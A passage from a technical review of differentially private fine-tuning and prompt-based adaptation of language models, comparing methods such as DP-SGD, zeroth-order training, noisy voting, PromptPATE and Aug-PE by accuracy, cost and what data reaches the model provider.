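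Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 patient notes as the pool, and one of them is Anna's. Someone who examines the model learns nothing about whether the secret subset included her note. But her note was used in the calculation at every step, whichever subset was secret. Someone who doesn't know the pool might therefore learn from the model that her note was in it, or even what the note said. Differential privacy limits both risks, but this guarantee limits neither. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover information about the pool, and they leave open how much an attacker could recover. The nine attacks they ran did no better than chance, but these tested only whether the secret subset could be told apart from the rest of the pool.

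Ertan and colleagues match their budgets to values of ε by comparing the highest success rate that each guarantee allows in a membership test. By that measure, 0.33 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit) corresponds to ε = 2, since both allow a success rate of about 88%. But the DP test is whether a record was in the data at all, while the PACZero test is whether a record from a known pool was in the chosen half. A developer who needs to protect everyone whose data went into training therefore can't treat the two values as equivalent.

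PACZero also has to process the whole pool at every step. With 1,000 records and 1,000 steps, this takes 2 million forward passes, and the number grows in proportion to pool size. Using smaller batches would require a new privacy analysis.

### What remains of the cost objection

These methods largely answer the memory part of the objection. They also cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that private training becomes less practical as models grow. Larger models need more hardware with or without privacy, but privacy tends to reduce their accuracy less. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the drop was 5.7 points for OPT-1.3B and 3.4 for OPT-66B, in line with the summaries from GPT-2-XL and GPT-3.

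DP-ZO still needs a lot of data to perform well. With OPT-13B at ε = 1, it scored 74.9 on SQuAD after training on 250 examples, 82.3 with 1,000 and 84.3 with 5,000. Without privacy, the score was already 86.4 with 250 examples and rose only to 86.9 with 5,000. A developer with a few hundred records therefore loses much more performance to privacy than one with several thousand.

Training still takes many passes over the data. The original DP-LoRA experiments on language tasks used 20 passes with batches of 2,000, and the zeroth-order methods need far more. Developers also still have to search for good settings. Yu and colleagues tried four learning rates and four ranks for DP-LoRA. For DP-ZO, changing the clipping threshold from 1 to 0.05 raised the SQuAD score from 66 to 77, and Tang and colleagues also tried five learning rates. At 30 hours per run, trying each of the five rates once with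 OPT-13B would take more than six days, and every trial on the private records would add to the privacy loss.

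## What access DP-SGD needs and what an API gives

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that private training is incompatible with models available only through an API. How far this is true depends on what DP-SGD requires and what each API lets the customer do.

### What the developer has to control

Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, list three things that DP-SGD adds to ordinary training: customised batches, per-example clipping and carefully calibrated noise. The guarantee also depends on what leaves the training run. Whoever runs the algorithm must therefore be able to do the following:

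1. Limit each example's gradient before adding the gradients together.
2. Draw the batches at random and keep the draw secret. Subsampling strengthens privacy only if an attacker can't tell which batches contained a record.
3. Add noise to the sum before it changes any weights that other people will see or use.
4. Hold back everything computed from the records without noise, such as raw gradients and training losses.

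The last requirement doesn't apply to checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) if DP-SGD produced them, because the standard privacy accounting already covers an attacker who sees the weights after every step. Checkpoints from an ordinary training run on the same records don't have this protection.

Developers don't have to write DP-SGD themselves. JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.keras_api* shows an interface in which they set ε, δ, the clipping threshold and the batch size. The library then implements the algorithm, but it has to run where the weights are.

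### Five levels of access

The table compares the kinds of access customers commonly get. "Training steps" means an API that lets the customer direct each step of training while the provider's machines do the computing.

| Access | Clip each example | Choose the batches | Add noise to the update | Hold the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No | No |
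| Managed fine-tuning job | No | Barely | No | Usually not |
| Training steps | Not directly | Yes | No | Yes, with Tinker |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With text-only access, the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, and no training takes place. If the API also returns token probabilities, the customer can calculate the loss on an example. For instance, if the model gives the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.02. The zeroth-order methods of the previous section need only losses, but at slightly shifted weights, and this kind of API doesn't let the customer shift the weights.

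In a managed fine-tuning job, the customer uploads a file of examples, chooses a few settings and gets the name of a tuned model that stays on the provider's servers. The customer learns little about the training. AWS's reference for the *TrainingMetrics* class, which covers custom models on Amazon Bedrock, lists only the training loss. A customer could control the batches by uploading each one as a separate job, but could not clip the gradients or add noise to them.

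Downloadable weights meet all the requirements, and the developer doesn't need to own the hardware. DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) explains how to train Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on rented GPUs, including those in Google's cloud. The version with 4 billion parameters needs a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory. Wu and colleagues' claim that developers can't implement DP-SGD on cloud-hosted models therefore holds only for models that a provider serves through an API.

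### Tinker

The objection is hardest to apply to APIs for training steps, which came after Wu and colleagues' paper. Thinking Machines offers one called Tinker. According to its *Tinker Documentation*, the customer writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer, and the service does the computation on its GPUs. Tinker trains open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama with LoRA, and customers can download the results. Fireworks AI has an interface that uses the same calls.

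Thinking Machines gives customers only part of the control that DP-SGD needs, although it promises "full control over the training loop and all the algorithmic details". Most of the training happens through two calls. The first, `forward_backward`, takes a batch of examples from the customer, computes the gradients and adds them to a running total on the server. The second, `optim_step`, uses the total to update the weights. Poisson sampling is easy because the customer chooses each batch.

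Clipping is harder. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams*, which lists the settings for the update, includes a maximum gradient length, but this applies to the total gradient and not to each example's. Ordinary training uses such a limit to prevent erratic steps. Even with noise, it would be a very poor substitute for per-example clipping. If each gradient in a batch of 1,024 examples is clipped to length C, the sum can reach a length of 1,024C, and one record can shift it by at most C. If only the total is clipped to C, one extreme record can reverse the sum's direction, a shift of almost 2C. Relative to the influence of one record, the largest possible signal is then about 2,000 times smaller than with per-example clipping.

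Tinker lets the customer weight each example's loss in any way, but doesn't return the gradient lengths needed to clip examples by this method. The second pass of fast gradient clipping uses the length of each example's gradient to choose its weighting. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* describes the result of `forward_backward` as including gradients, but the output format in *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* has fields only for losses and metrics. For a custom loss, according to *Custom Loss Functions*, the server sends back the log-probabilities of the target tokens, the customer's computer works out how the loss depends on them, and the server turns the result into gradients for the model's weights. This takes one and a half times as much computation as a normal step.

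Tinker's update settings don't include noise either, and customers can't add it another way. They can download their trained weights and add noise to the copy, but they can't continue training from it on Tinker, which loads only checkpoints already stored on the service. Gradients from random public text wouldn't replace the Gaussian noise, because they cover only some directions and a private record could push the weights in a direction they miss.

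An interface like this would support standard DP-SGD if it also had a per-example clipping threshold and a noise multiplier for the update.

Zeroth-order training may already be possible. Instead of a purely random direction, the customer would use one that the server computes from public or random text:

1. Save the current weights.
2. Train for one small step on the public text, then use Tinker's `forward` call to get each private example's loss without changing the weights.
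3. Reload the saved weights, take the same step in the opposite direction and get the losses again.
4. On the customer's own computer, turn the losses into a noisy sum of clipped slopes, as in DPZero.
5. Reload the saved weights and move them along the public direction by an amount that depends on the noisy result.

The private records would affect the weights only through one noisy number per step, so DPZero's privacy argument would still apply. The final weights could be poor, because DPZero's theory and experiments rely on directions drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. The method would also be slow, since the 75,000 steps that Tang and colleagues used would take more than half a million calls to the service.

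### Three workarounds for managed jobs

A customer with access only to a managed fine-tuning service can't recreate DP-SGD by running a separate job for each example, because the provider keeps the weights. If a job trained for a single step on one example, the customer would need the change in the weights to work out that example's gradient and clip it. The change in the model's answers isn't enough to reconstruct the gradient. Even with access to the weights, the customer would have to combine the clipped gradients, add noise and upload the result as the starting point for the next step. With as many steps and examples as in Tang and colleagues' DP-SGD runs, this would take 12,800 jobs.

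Adding noise only once, to the finished weights, would avoid these repeated uploads. Customers of most managed services can't do this because they never receive the weights. It also works badly when the weights are available, as on Tinker, because the amount of noise has to match the largest change one record could cause in the final model.

For a large neural network, the only simple limit on that change is very loose. If each of T steps moves the weights by at most a distance s, the final weights lie within Ts of the starting point, whatever the data, so two runs on neighbouring datasets can finish as much as 2Ts apart. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise along any single direction would typically be twice the greatest distance the weights could have moved in training, which would erase whatever the model had learned.

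The third workaround, noisy voting, does give a valid guarantee. The customer divides the records into separate shards and starts an ordinary fine-tuning job for each one. All the tuned models vote on each question, the customer adds noise to the count for each possible answer, and the end user sees only the winner. One record can influence only the model trained on its shard, no matter how the provider trains that model.

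Wu and colleagues prove the guarantee for votes among differently prompted copies of a model, and the same calculation applies here. If a record changes one model's vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the list of counts moves by a distance of √2. Noise with a standard deviation of

2√(ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

on each count then gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 13.7 votes. With 100 models and two possible answers, a unanimous vote practically always survives the noise, while the majority answer in a 60–40 split wins about 85% of the time.

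Each answer uses the private data again, so answering 1,000 questions within the same total budget requires increasing the noise by a factor of √1,000, to about 433 votes. Even a unanimous answer would then win only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which gets around this limit. The tuned models vote on a limited number of public questions, and the customer trains a new model on the winning answers. By the post-processing property, the new model can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. The customer could even train it with another managed job, and so get a differentially private version of a closed model through an API that doesn't support differential privacy.

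With 10,000 records and 100 shards, each model learns from only 100 records, and the customer pays for 101 training jobs. The method also needs suitable public questions and works best when there are few possible answers, because models rarely produce identical long texts. Voting among prompts needs no training jobs, which is a reason to prefer it when tuned models would not be much better.

### DP-SGD run by the provider

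Ma and Rajtmajer repeat the objection that DP-SGD requires access that customers do not have with closed models. This is true for customers who want to run DP-SGD themselves, but the providers have the weights and control the training, so they could run it for a customer.

If a fine-tuning API offered DP-SGD, the customer would upload the examples and choose ε and δ. The customer would also need to supply an identifier for each person if the guarantee is to cover everything that person contributed. The provider would return the tuned model and report the noise multiplier, the sampling method and the number of steps. The provider would also have to count repeated jobs on the same records against a single privacy budget.

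Google seems well placed to offer such a service. It trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD, and Balle and McKenna report that its open-source JAX-Privacy library has powered internal production systems. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk given in June by a Google engineer, presents a complete workflow for private fine-tuning, including the threat model, the extra computing, a comparison of memorisation before and after, and deployment in the cloud. Like DeepMind's tutorial, the workflow uses Gemma and JAX-Privacy. In both, developers train an open-weight model themselves, and neither describes a managed service that would fine-tune Google's closed Gemini models with a privacy guarantee.

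Customers of such a service would also have to trust the provider to run the algorithm correctly. A model trained with too little noise looks like one trained correctly, though it may be more accurate. Customers could plant random strings in their data and try to extract them from the model afterwards, as Noor and colleagues did. This test can expose a faulty implementation, but it can't prove that the stated ε is right.

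### Protection from end users and from the provider

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, distinguishes six kinds of attacker. Two matter most here. One is a user who can only send queries to a model. The other is the provider, or a company that relays traffic to it, which sees all the customer's data.

If the provider ran DP-SGD, it would limit what the first kind of attacker could learn. For example, if a hospital tuned a model on patient notes and let the public ask it questions, the guarantee would hold against every user and against a thief who later stole the tuned weights. It would be less useful to a clinic whose model answers only the doctors who can already read the notes.

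The provider would still receive the notes, since its machines need them to compute the gradients. Hardware can prevent the provider's staff from reading them. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the data in its memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program that is running. The customer checks the attestation before releasing the key to the data. The customer must still trust the hardware manufacturer and the program, but not the provider's staff.

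Confidential computing and DP-SGD protect against different things:

| Arrangement | Limits what end users can extract | Keeps the records from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary managed fine-tuning | No | No |
| DP-SGD run by the provider | Yes | No |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on confidential hardware | No | Yes |
| DP-SGD on confidential hardware | Yes | Yes |
| DP-SGD on the customer's own machines | Yes | Yes |

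Combining the two would also ease the problem of trust, because the attestation could show that the program was a particular implementation of DP-SGD. But a customer can't set this up alone. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider requires the provider's cooperation. On their own, customers can instead avoid sending the records, either by training an open-weight model themselves or by sending only private synthetic text.

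None of the arrangements with DP-SGD protects the prompts people send to the finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8, giving it 1,500 new text passages and recording its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. At every ε, the researchers matched every hidden state to the right passage. A hospital that sends new patient notes to its privately tuned model therefore still has to trust whoever runs the model.

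### Managed fine-tuning in late 2026

Provider-run DP and voting among tuned models both require providers to keep offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages. The dates come from OpenAI's current list of retirements and an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
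| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled removal of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

Tuned models otherwise keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January can use the tuned model for less than two weeks before having to move to a different base model.

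Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and has kept fine-tuning open for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's developer blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these two models. Existing customers could keep training them until at least the end of September 2026 and can use the tuned versions until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and the tuned versions keep running for another year.

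Amazon's Bedrock has an interface for custom training jobs, though the choice of models matters more to customers than the interface. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives instructions for tuning its closed models. *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026), a February guide by a Google developer advocate, recommends considering fine-tuning when Gemini's answers aren't consistent enough, for example in following a company's style or an unusual data format. Google has also introduced managed tuning of open models, which *From research to production* describes as a preview.

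*DP-SelFT* notes that providers that still offer fine-tuning usually do so for only some of their models, and that customers often cannot fine-tune the newer or more capable ones. The access objection has therefore become stronger for OpenAI's models since 2023. Customers mostly have to use prompts to adapt the newest ones to private data.

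## Adapting a closed model privately without its weights

A customer who can only send text to a model can still adapt it by placing examples in the prompt, but these examples can leak too. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 Babbage, a small commercial model of the time, prompts that each contained one labelled example. They then tried to distinguish that example from 50 others using only the probability the model gave to each one's correct label. The attack averaged 84 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

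Several methods limit such leaks without access to the weights. Some use part of the privacy budget for every answer, while others use the budget once, to produce a prompt or synthetic dataset that the customer can reuse as often as needed.

### A noisy vote among prompts

DP in-context learning, which Wu and colleagues proposed in place of DP-SGD, resembles the vote among tuned models in the previous section, with prompts as the voters. Wu and colleagues call it private prediction, because it protects each answer instead of a set of trained weights. For every question, the software goes through these steps:

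1. Draw a random sample of the private records and split it into separate groups, for example ten groups of four.
2. Put each group in front of the question as examples and send the ten prompts to the model.
3. Count how often each answer comes back.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every count and give the user only the answer with the highest noisy count.

Suppose the records are film reviews and the question is whether a new review is positive or negative. Eight prompts return "positive" and two return "negative". Adding random noise of −1.5 and 2 changes the counts to 6.5 and 4, so the user sees "positive".

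Anna's review is in one of the ten prompts. Removing it can change only that prompt's answer, for example from positive to negative, which would turn the counts from (8, 2) into (7, 3). This is a change of length √2, as in the vote among tuned models, and it doesn't grow with the number of possible answers. To hide a change of length Δ, the Gaussian mechanism uses noise with a standard deviation of Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Setting Δ = √2 gives the formula in the previous section.

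By that formula, answering 10,000 questions at a total ε of 1 would require noise of nearly 700 votes on each count, far more than the ten votes being counted. Wu and colleagues reduce the noise needed by randomly sampling about 40 of some 8,000 records for each question, so any one record is used for only about one question in 200. By a standard approximation, the noise then falls to roughly three votes. With two possible answers, the majority wins about 99% of the time if all ten prompts agree, 92% of the time in an 8–2 split and 68% in a 6–4 split.

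The table shows percentage accuracy on the SST-2 film reviews and two other tasks. AGNews involves classifying news articles by topic, and TREC involves classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. Ada, Babbage and Davinci are versions of GPT-3 with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters.

| Task and model | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | Ten votes, no noise | One prompt, no privacy |
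|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Babbage | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| AGNews, Babbage | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| TREC, Babbage | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| TREC, Davinci | 79.6 | 73.3 | 83.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 |
| SST-2, Ada | 86.2 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 70.9 |

On AGNews, the private vote at ε = 1 was more accurate than even a single prompt with four private examples and no noise. A single prompt's accuracy depends heavily on which examples it contains, and voting across prompts reduces this dependence.

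Babbage hardly improved on TREC. Noise can't be the reason, since ten votes without noise did no better. Two other teams, whose methods appear below, got much better results from the same model on this task after recalibrating the probabilities it gave to the labels. The way Wu and colleagues prompted Babbage may therefore explain part of the failure.

The noise did hurt Davinci on TREC, where at ε = 1 it scored six points lower than with no examples. With Ada, examples reduced accuracy on SST-2 whether or not the method added noise. Wu and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that examples help before deploying the method. Adding more examples per prompt can also reduce accuracy, because each question then uses a larger share of the records and so requires more noise. Accuracy fell by about 10% with eight examples and 20% with sixteen.

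### Answers in free text

Voting works only if different prompts return the same answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so two prompts would rarely return the same one. Prompts would agree more often if they voted on one token at a time, but a 100-token answer would then use the privacy budget 100 times. Wu and colleagues instead use one of two methods to find what the answers have in common.

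Embedding aggregation uses a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The software averages the lists and adds noise. It then has the language model write a set of candidate answers without any private examples, and releases the candidate closest to the noisy average. The result can't be better than the best candidate the model wrote without those examples.

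Keyword aggregation counts how many answers contain each word, privately selects the most frequent words and prompts the model again with those words as suggestions. If the possible words are known in advance, it can draw a whole ranked list at once, favouring lists of words with high counts. When summarising a conversation, for example, it can take the possible words from the conversation.

For an open-ended vocabulary, Wu and colleagues use propose-test-release. One record can change only one answer, so it can change each word's count by at most 1 and the gap between two counts by at most 2. If the count of the 20th most frequent word exceeds that of the 21st by more than 2, the top 20 words are the same with or without any one record, and the software can release them without noise. It checks the gap with a noisy test, and if the test fails, it can use an answer written without private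 examples.

The team tested both approaches on questions about scanned documents, such as an invoice's number, using an open-weight model of 13 billion parameters and 100 prompts per question. At ε = 1, keyword aggregation scored 59.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and embedding aggregation scored 37.8. The model scored 19.1 without examples and 50.7 with one private example and no privacy protection. The gains were smaller for chat summaries, which run to several sentences. The best keyword method scored 30.5 at ε = 1, compared with 27.0 without examples and 34.8 with four private examples and no privacy protection.

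Joo, Koh and Jung (2025), in *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, add public examples to improve long answers. Their software sends the model 100 prompts with private examples and 100 with public ones, then groups all the answers by meaning with a differentially private clustering algorithm. It represents each group with whichever answer to a public-example prompt is nearest the group's centre. The model then chooses the best answer from those representing the largest groups. This last step adds no privacy loss because it doesn't use the private records.

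They tested the method on patients' questions to doctors, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers and GPT-4o rating them from 1 to 5:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with public examples | 2.82 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| Keywords with public examples | 2.58 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Keywords, private examples only | 2.52 | 2.59 | 2.68 |

A simple prompt with four public examples from a different medical website scored 2.75. At ε = 1, clustering scored only 0.07 points higher than this prompt, which used no private records, and did worse on two of the three measures of word overlap. The private records made a clearer difference at ε = 3.

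### The limit on the number of questions

Private prediction uses up some of the privacy budget with every answer, so the developer must set the noise for a fixed number of questions. Wu and colleagues allowed for 10,000 questions in the classification tests and 100 in the test on scanned documents. A customer-service system that received 10,000 questions a day would reach the higher limit on its first day. After that, the service must stop using the records or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

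A larger dataset allows more questions for the same privacy loss. For a given amount of noise, the total loss depends roughly on q√T, where q is the share of the records used for each question and T is the number of questions. In the classification tests, using 40 of 8,000 records for each of 10,000 questions gives a value of 0.5. The scanned-document task had 221,329 training records and used about 100 for each question, so q√T reaches 0.5 only after about 1.2 million questions. This is consistent with the finding that performance on that task held steady for up to a million questions. A clinic with 500 records that used 40 for each question would reach 0.5 after about 40 questions.

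### Prompts that customers can reuse

A customer can avoid this limit by using the private records once to write a prompt. If the prompt is differentially private, then so is every answer the model gives with it, by the post-processing property.

PromptPATE, by Duan and colleagues, applies the PATE method from the previous section to prompts. It needs public texts similar to the private ones, but they don't have to be labelled. The customer writes 200 prompts, each containing a different private example, and the model labels every public text once with each prompt. These answers count as votes. The software discards texts on which the votes are too divided and adds noise to the votes on the rest. The customer then tries the newly labelled texts as prompt examples and keeps the one that works best. This comparison also uses the noisy labels, because testing on private records would further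 weaken the privacy guarantee.

The main experiments used Babbage and up to 500 public texts per task. All the private results below have ε < 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The DBPedia task is to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry.

| Task | No examples | Public texts from the same source | Public texts from another source | Best private example, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 93.8 |
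| AGNews | 62.0 | 71.7 | 67.9 | 78.2 |
| TREC | 40.7 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| DBPedia | 44.2 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

Accuracy on DBPedia stopped improving after about 100 public texts, which keeps the privacy loss low. Most of the prompts also agreed, which lowers the loss further because a near-unanimous vote hardly depends on any one record. Because the reported ε reflects this agreement, it depends partly on the private data, and publishing it could reveal a little about them.

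Private few-shot generation needs no public texts. Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, have a model write new examples one token at a time. For each token, the software:

1. draws a fresh sample of private records with the desired label and splits it into groups;
2. prompts the model with each group and the text written so far, and collects the probabilities of the next token;
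3. keeps only the 100 tokens that the model finds most likely without seeing any private records;
4. averages the groups' probabilities for these tokens, adds noise and appends the token with the highest result.

The privacy loss adds up over the tokens of a few short examples and then stops growing. But the method requires token probabilities, which not every API returns.

To find out how much the private records contributed, the researchers also had the model invent examples from an instruction alone. The table's "Invented" column shows the results with these examples. The tests used four examples per prompt, and all figures are accuracy in percent.

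| Task and model | No examples | Invented | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, Babbage | 47.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| TREC, Babbage | 35.4 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| DBPedia, Babbage | 30.4 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| DBPedia, Davinci | 38.6 | 90.4 | – | 87.2 | 88.9 |

On AGNews, invented examples did better than private ones at ε = 1. On DBPedia, the private records helped Babbage a great deal but gave the much larger Davinci no advantage. Comparing private examples only with a prompt that has no examples can therefore greatly overstate what private data add. This probably also affects the results of Wu and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues on the same kinds of task. Capable models have already learned what news articles and encyclopedia entries look like. Private records should matter more in fields where public text is scarce, but these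 tests didn't cover any such field.

Tang, Shin and colleagues set δ to 1/n, a looser value than is usually advised, where n is the number of private records. They calculate that the AGNews result for ε = 1 also satisfies ε = 1.9 with a δ ten times smaller.

*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids sending the private examples to the provider. PromptPATE sends them while the prompts vote, and few-shot generation does so if the provider's model writes the new examples. With DP-OPT, an open-weight model on the customer's own machine writes an instruction for the task. Many copies of the model each see a different set of private examples, and a noisy vote among them determines the wording. Only the finished prompt goes to the closed model.

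Noise is necessary here even though the records stay local. A similar method without differential privacy copied three training examples word for word into the prompt it wrote for SST-2.

DP-OPT depends on a small model's ability to write prompts that suit a larger one. Hong and colleagues tested this without privacy protection. They had the open-weight model Vicuna-7b write prompts for itself, then used those prompts with the commercial model DaVinci-003. Accuracy rose from 60% to 71% on TREC and from 62% to 77% on another task, and stayed at 93% on SST-2. They report that, on GPT-3.5, differentially private prompts from Vicuna-7b were competitive with ordinary prompts containing private examples.

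### Private synthetic text

A customer can produce a whole synthetic dataset instead of a few examples. Post-processing does not weaken differential privacy, so text generated by a differentially private method keeps its guarantee in every later use. The customer can put the text into prompts, upload it to a managed fine-tuning job or publish it. The provider's staff can read all of it and still learn no more about Anna's record than the guarantee allows. A closed model fine-tuned on this text has the same guarantee, even though its provider never ran DP-SGD.

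One way to produce differentially private synthetic text is to fine-tune an open-weight model with DP-SGD on the customer's own machines and then sample from it. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies in which models trained on such text performed about as well as models trained directly on the real data with differential privacy. The customer still bears the cost of private training, but the model trained with DP-SGD can be different from the one they finally use.

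The approach can fail badly with little data and a weak model. Ma and Rajtmajer fine-tuned DistilGPT2 with DP-SGD on 8,948 Reddit posts about financial hardship. At ε = 4, the posts it generated were mostly incoherent. A small test model trained on them predicted the next word of real posts with 4.8% accuracy, compared with 17.9% when DistilGPT2 was trained without noise. Noise has done much less harm to larger models in private fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence of what a current open-weight model could produce.

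### Steering an API with private votes

Private Evolution produces synthetic text without training a model. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images. A large model can produce something close to a private record, but rarely does so by chance, so the method uses private votes to steer it in the right direction. Aug-PE, the version for text by Xie and colleagues, repeats the kind of vote that *DP-SelFT* uses to choose synthetic texts:

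1. Ask the API for a large number of texts from a general description, such as "restaurant review", with random keywords for variety.
2. On the customer's machine, compute embeddings of these texts and of the private records.
3. Let each private record vote for the most similar synthetic text, add Gaussian noise to the counts and keep the winners.
4. Ask the API to rephrase each of them in several ways or to fill in words that the software has blanked out. Add the new versions to the pool and return to step 2.

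After a fixed number of rounds, the texts that survive the last vote form the synthetic dataset. The requests in step 4 also specify a slightly different length each time, so that over several rounds the votes can favour lengths typical of the real records. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a 2025 guide to private synthetic data, notes that public data resembling the private records can serve as the first pool in place of text from the model.

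Each record casts one vote per round, so adding or removing a record changes one count by 1. This is less than in DP in-context learning, where a vote moves from one answer to another and the counts change by √2 in Euclidean distance. At a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single round needs noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 votes. If there are ten rounds, each needs noise of about 12 votes.

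The noise matters less when there are many records for each synthetic text. With 100,000 records and 2,000 texts, each text gets 50 votes on average, and popular ones stand out from the noise. With 5,000 records the average is 2.5, and over ten rounds, which texts survive would depend largely on chance.

Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on Yelp reviews, peer reviews from a 2023 machine learning conference and medical abstracts from August 2023. They chose the last two because they were probably not in the models' training data. With the same GPT-2 models and ε between 1 and 4, Aug-PE's text was about as useful as text from models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, and in some cases better. Replacing GPT-2 with GPT-3.5, which outside researchers can't fine-tune with DP-SGD, improved the results significantly.

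Aug-PE can only choose among texts that the model writes without seeing any private records. In Ma and Rajtmajer's tests on the Reddit posts, it produced fluent but generic accounts of homelessness, with none of the details about families and debts that make real posts informative. With GPT-4o-mini, the test model's accuracy was 32.2% at ε = 4, 31.8% at ε = 2 and 32.3% at ε = 1. If the votes had contributed much, accuracy should have dropped as ε fell and the noise increased. But a run without noise scored only 19.9%, so other differences between the runs must have had a large effect.

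### Writing from private seeds

Ma and Rajtmajer designed a method, RPSG, to keep more of the detail. It starts from real posts, which they call private seeds. RPSG removes obvious personal details from each seed, and an open-weight model writes five summaries of it. RPSG then rates each summary's similarity to the seed, adds noise to the ratings and keeps the summary with the highest noisy rating. A language model, which may be closed, rewrites this summary twice. Finally, filters remove the texts closest to the seeds, those that look memorised and any remaining personal details.

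The formal guarantee covers only the choice among the five summaries. If Anna's post is a seed, all five summaries are about it, and the noise affects only which one goes forward. None of the five would exist without her post, so adding noise to the choice can't conceal that her post was used. The filter for similar texts also compares the output with the seeds, so it isn't post-processing. The stated ε therefore doesn't apply to the synthetic dataset.

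In an example from the paper, run without noise, the synthetic version of a post kept the writer's family structure, a child's diagnosis and how far behind on rent the family was. Adding noise would only have changed which summary of the same post the software used.

RPSG's resistance to attacks seems to come mainly from its filter for memorised text. In tests without noise, attacks that guess whether a post was among the seeds scored close to 0 or 100 in most settings before filtering. Both extremes mean almost complete success, because an attacker can reverse the guesses. After filtering, the scores were much closer to 50, which is chance. Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who combine many synthetic texts to profile one person.

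Despite the extra detail, RPSG was less useful than Aug-PE in the runs with noise. With GPT-4o-mini, the test model's accuracy was 21% to 25% for RPSG and about 32% for Aug-PE. With Phi-4, an open-weight model, it was 30% to 33% for RPSG and about 35% for Aug-PE.

### What reaches the provider

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compares who sees which data under the four prompt-based methods from 2023. All four limit what end users can learn about the private records. But DP in-context learning and PromptPATE put raw records into prompts, and so does few-shot generation if it uses the provider's model. The table extends this comparison to the other methods, for cases where the final model is closed and accessed through an API.

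| Method | What the customer needs besides the API | Questions | Do raw records reach the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP in-context learning | Nothing | Limited | Yes, with every question |
| Clustering with public examples | Public examples | Limited | Yes, with every question |
| PromptPATE | Public texts | Unlimited | Yes, during labelling |
| Few-shot generation, provider's model | Token probabilities | Unlimited | Yes, during generation |
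| Few-shot generation, local model | An open-weight model | Unlimited | No |
| DP-OPT | An open-weight model | Unlimited | No |
| DP-SGD and sampling | An open-weight model and hardware to train it | Unlimited | No |
| Aug-PE | A local embedding model | Unlimited | No |
| RPSG | A local model to write summaries | Unlimited | No, but summaries of individual records do |

Whether records reach a provider also depends on the embedding model. Wu et al. and Joo et al. both used an OpenAI embedding model. Using one with Aug-PE would send every private record to OpenAI, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

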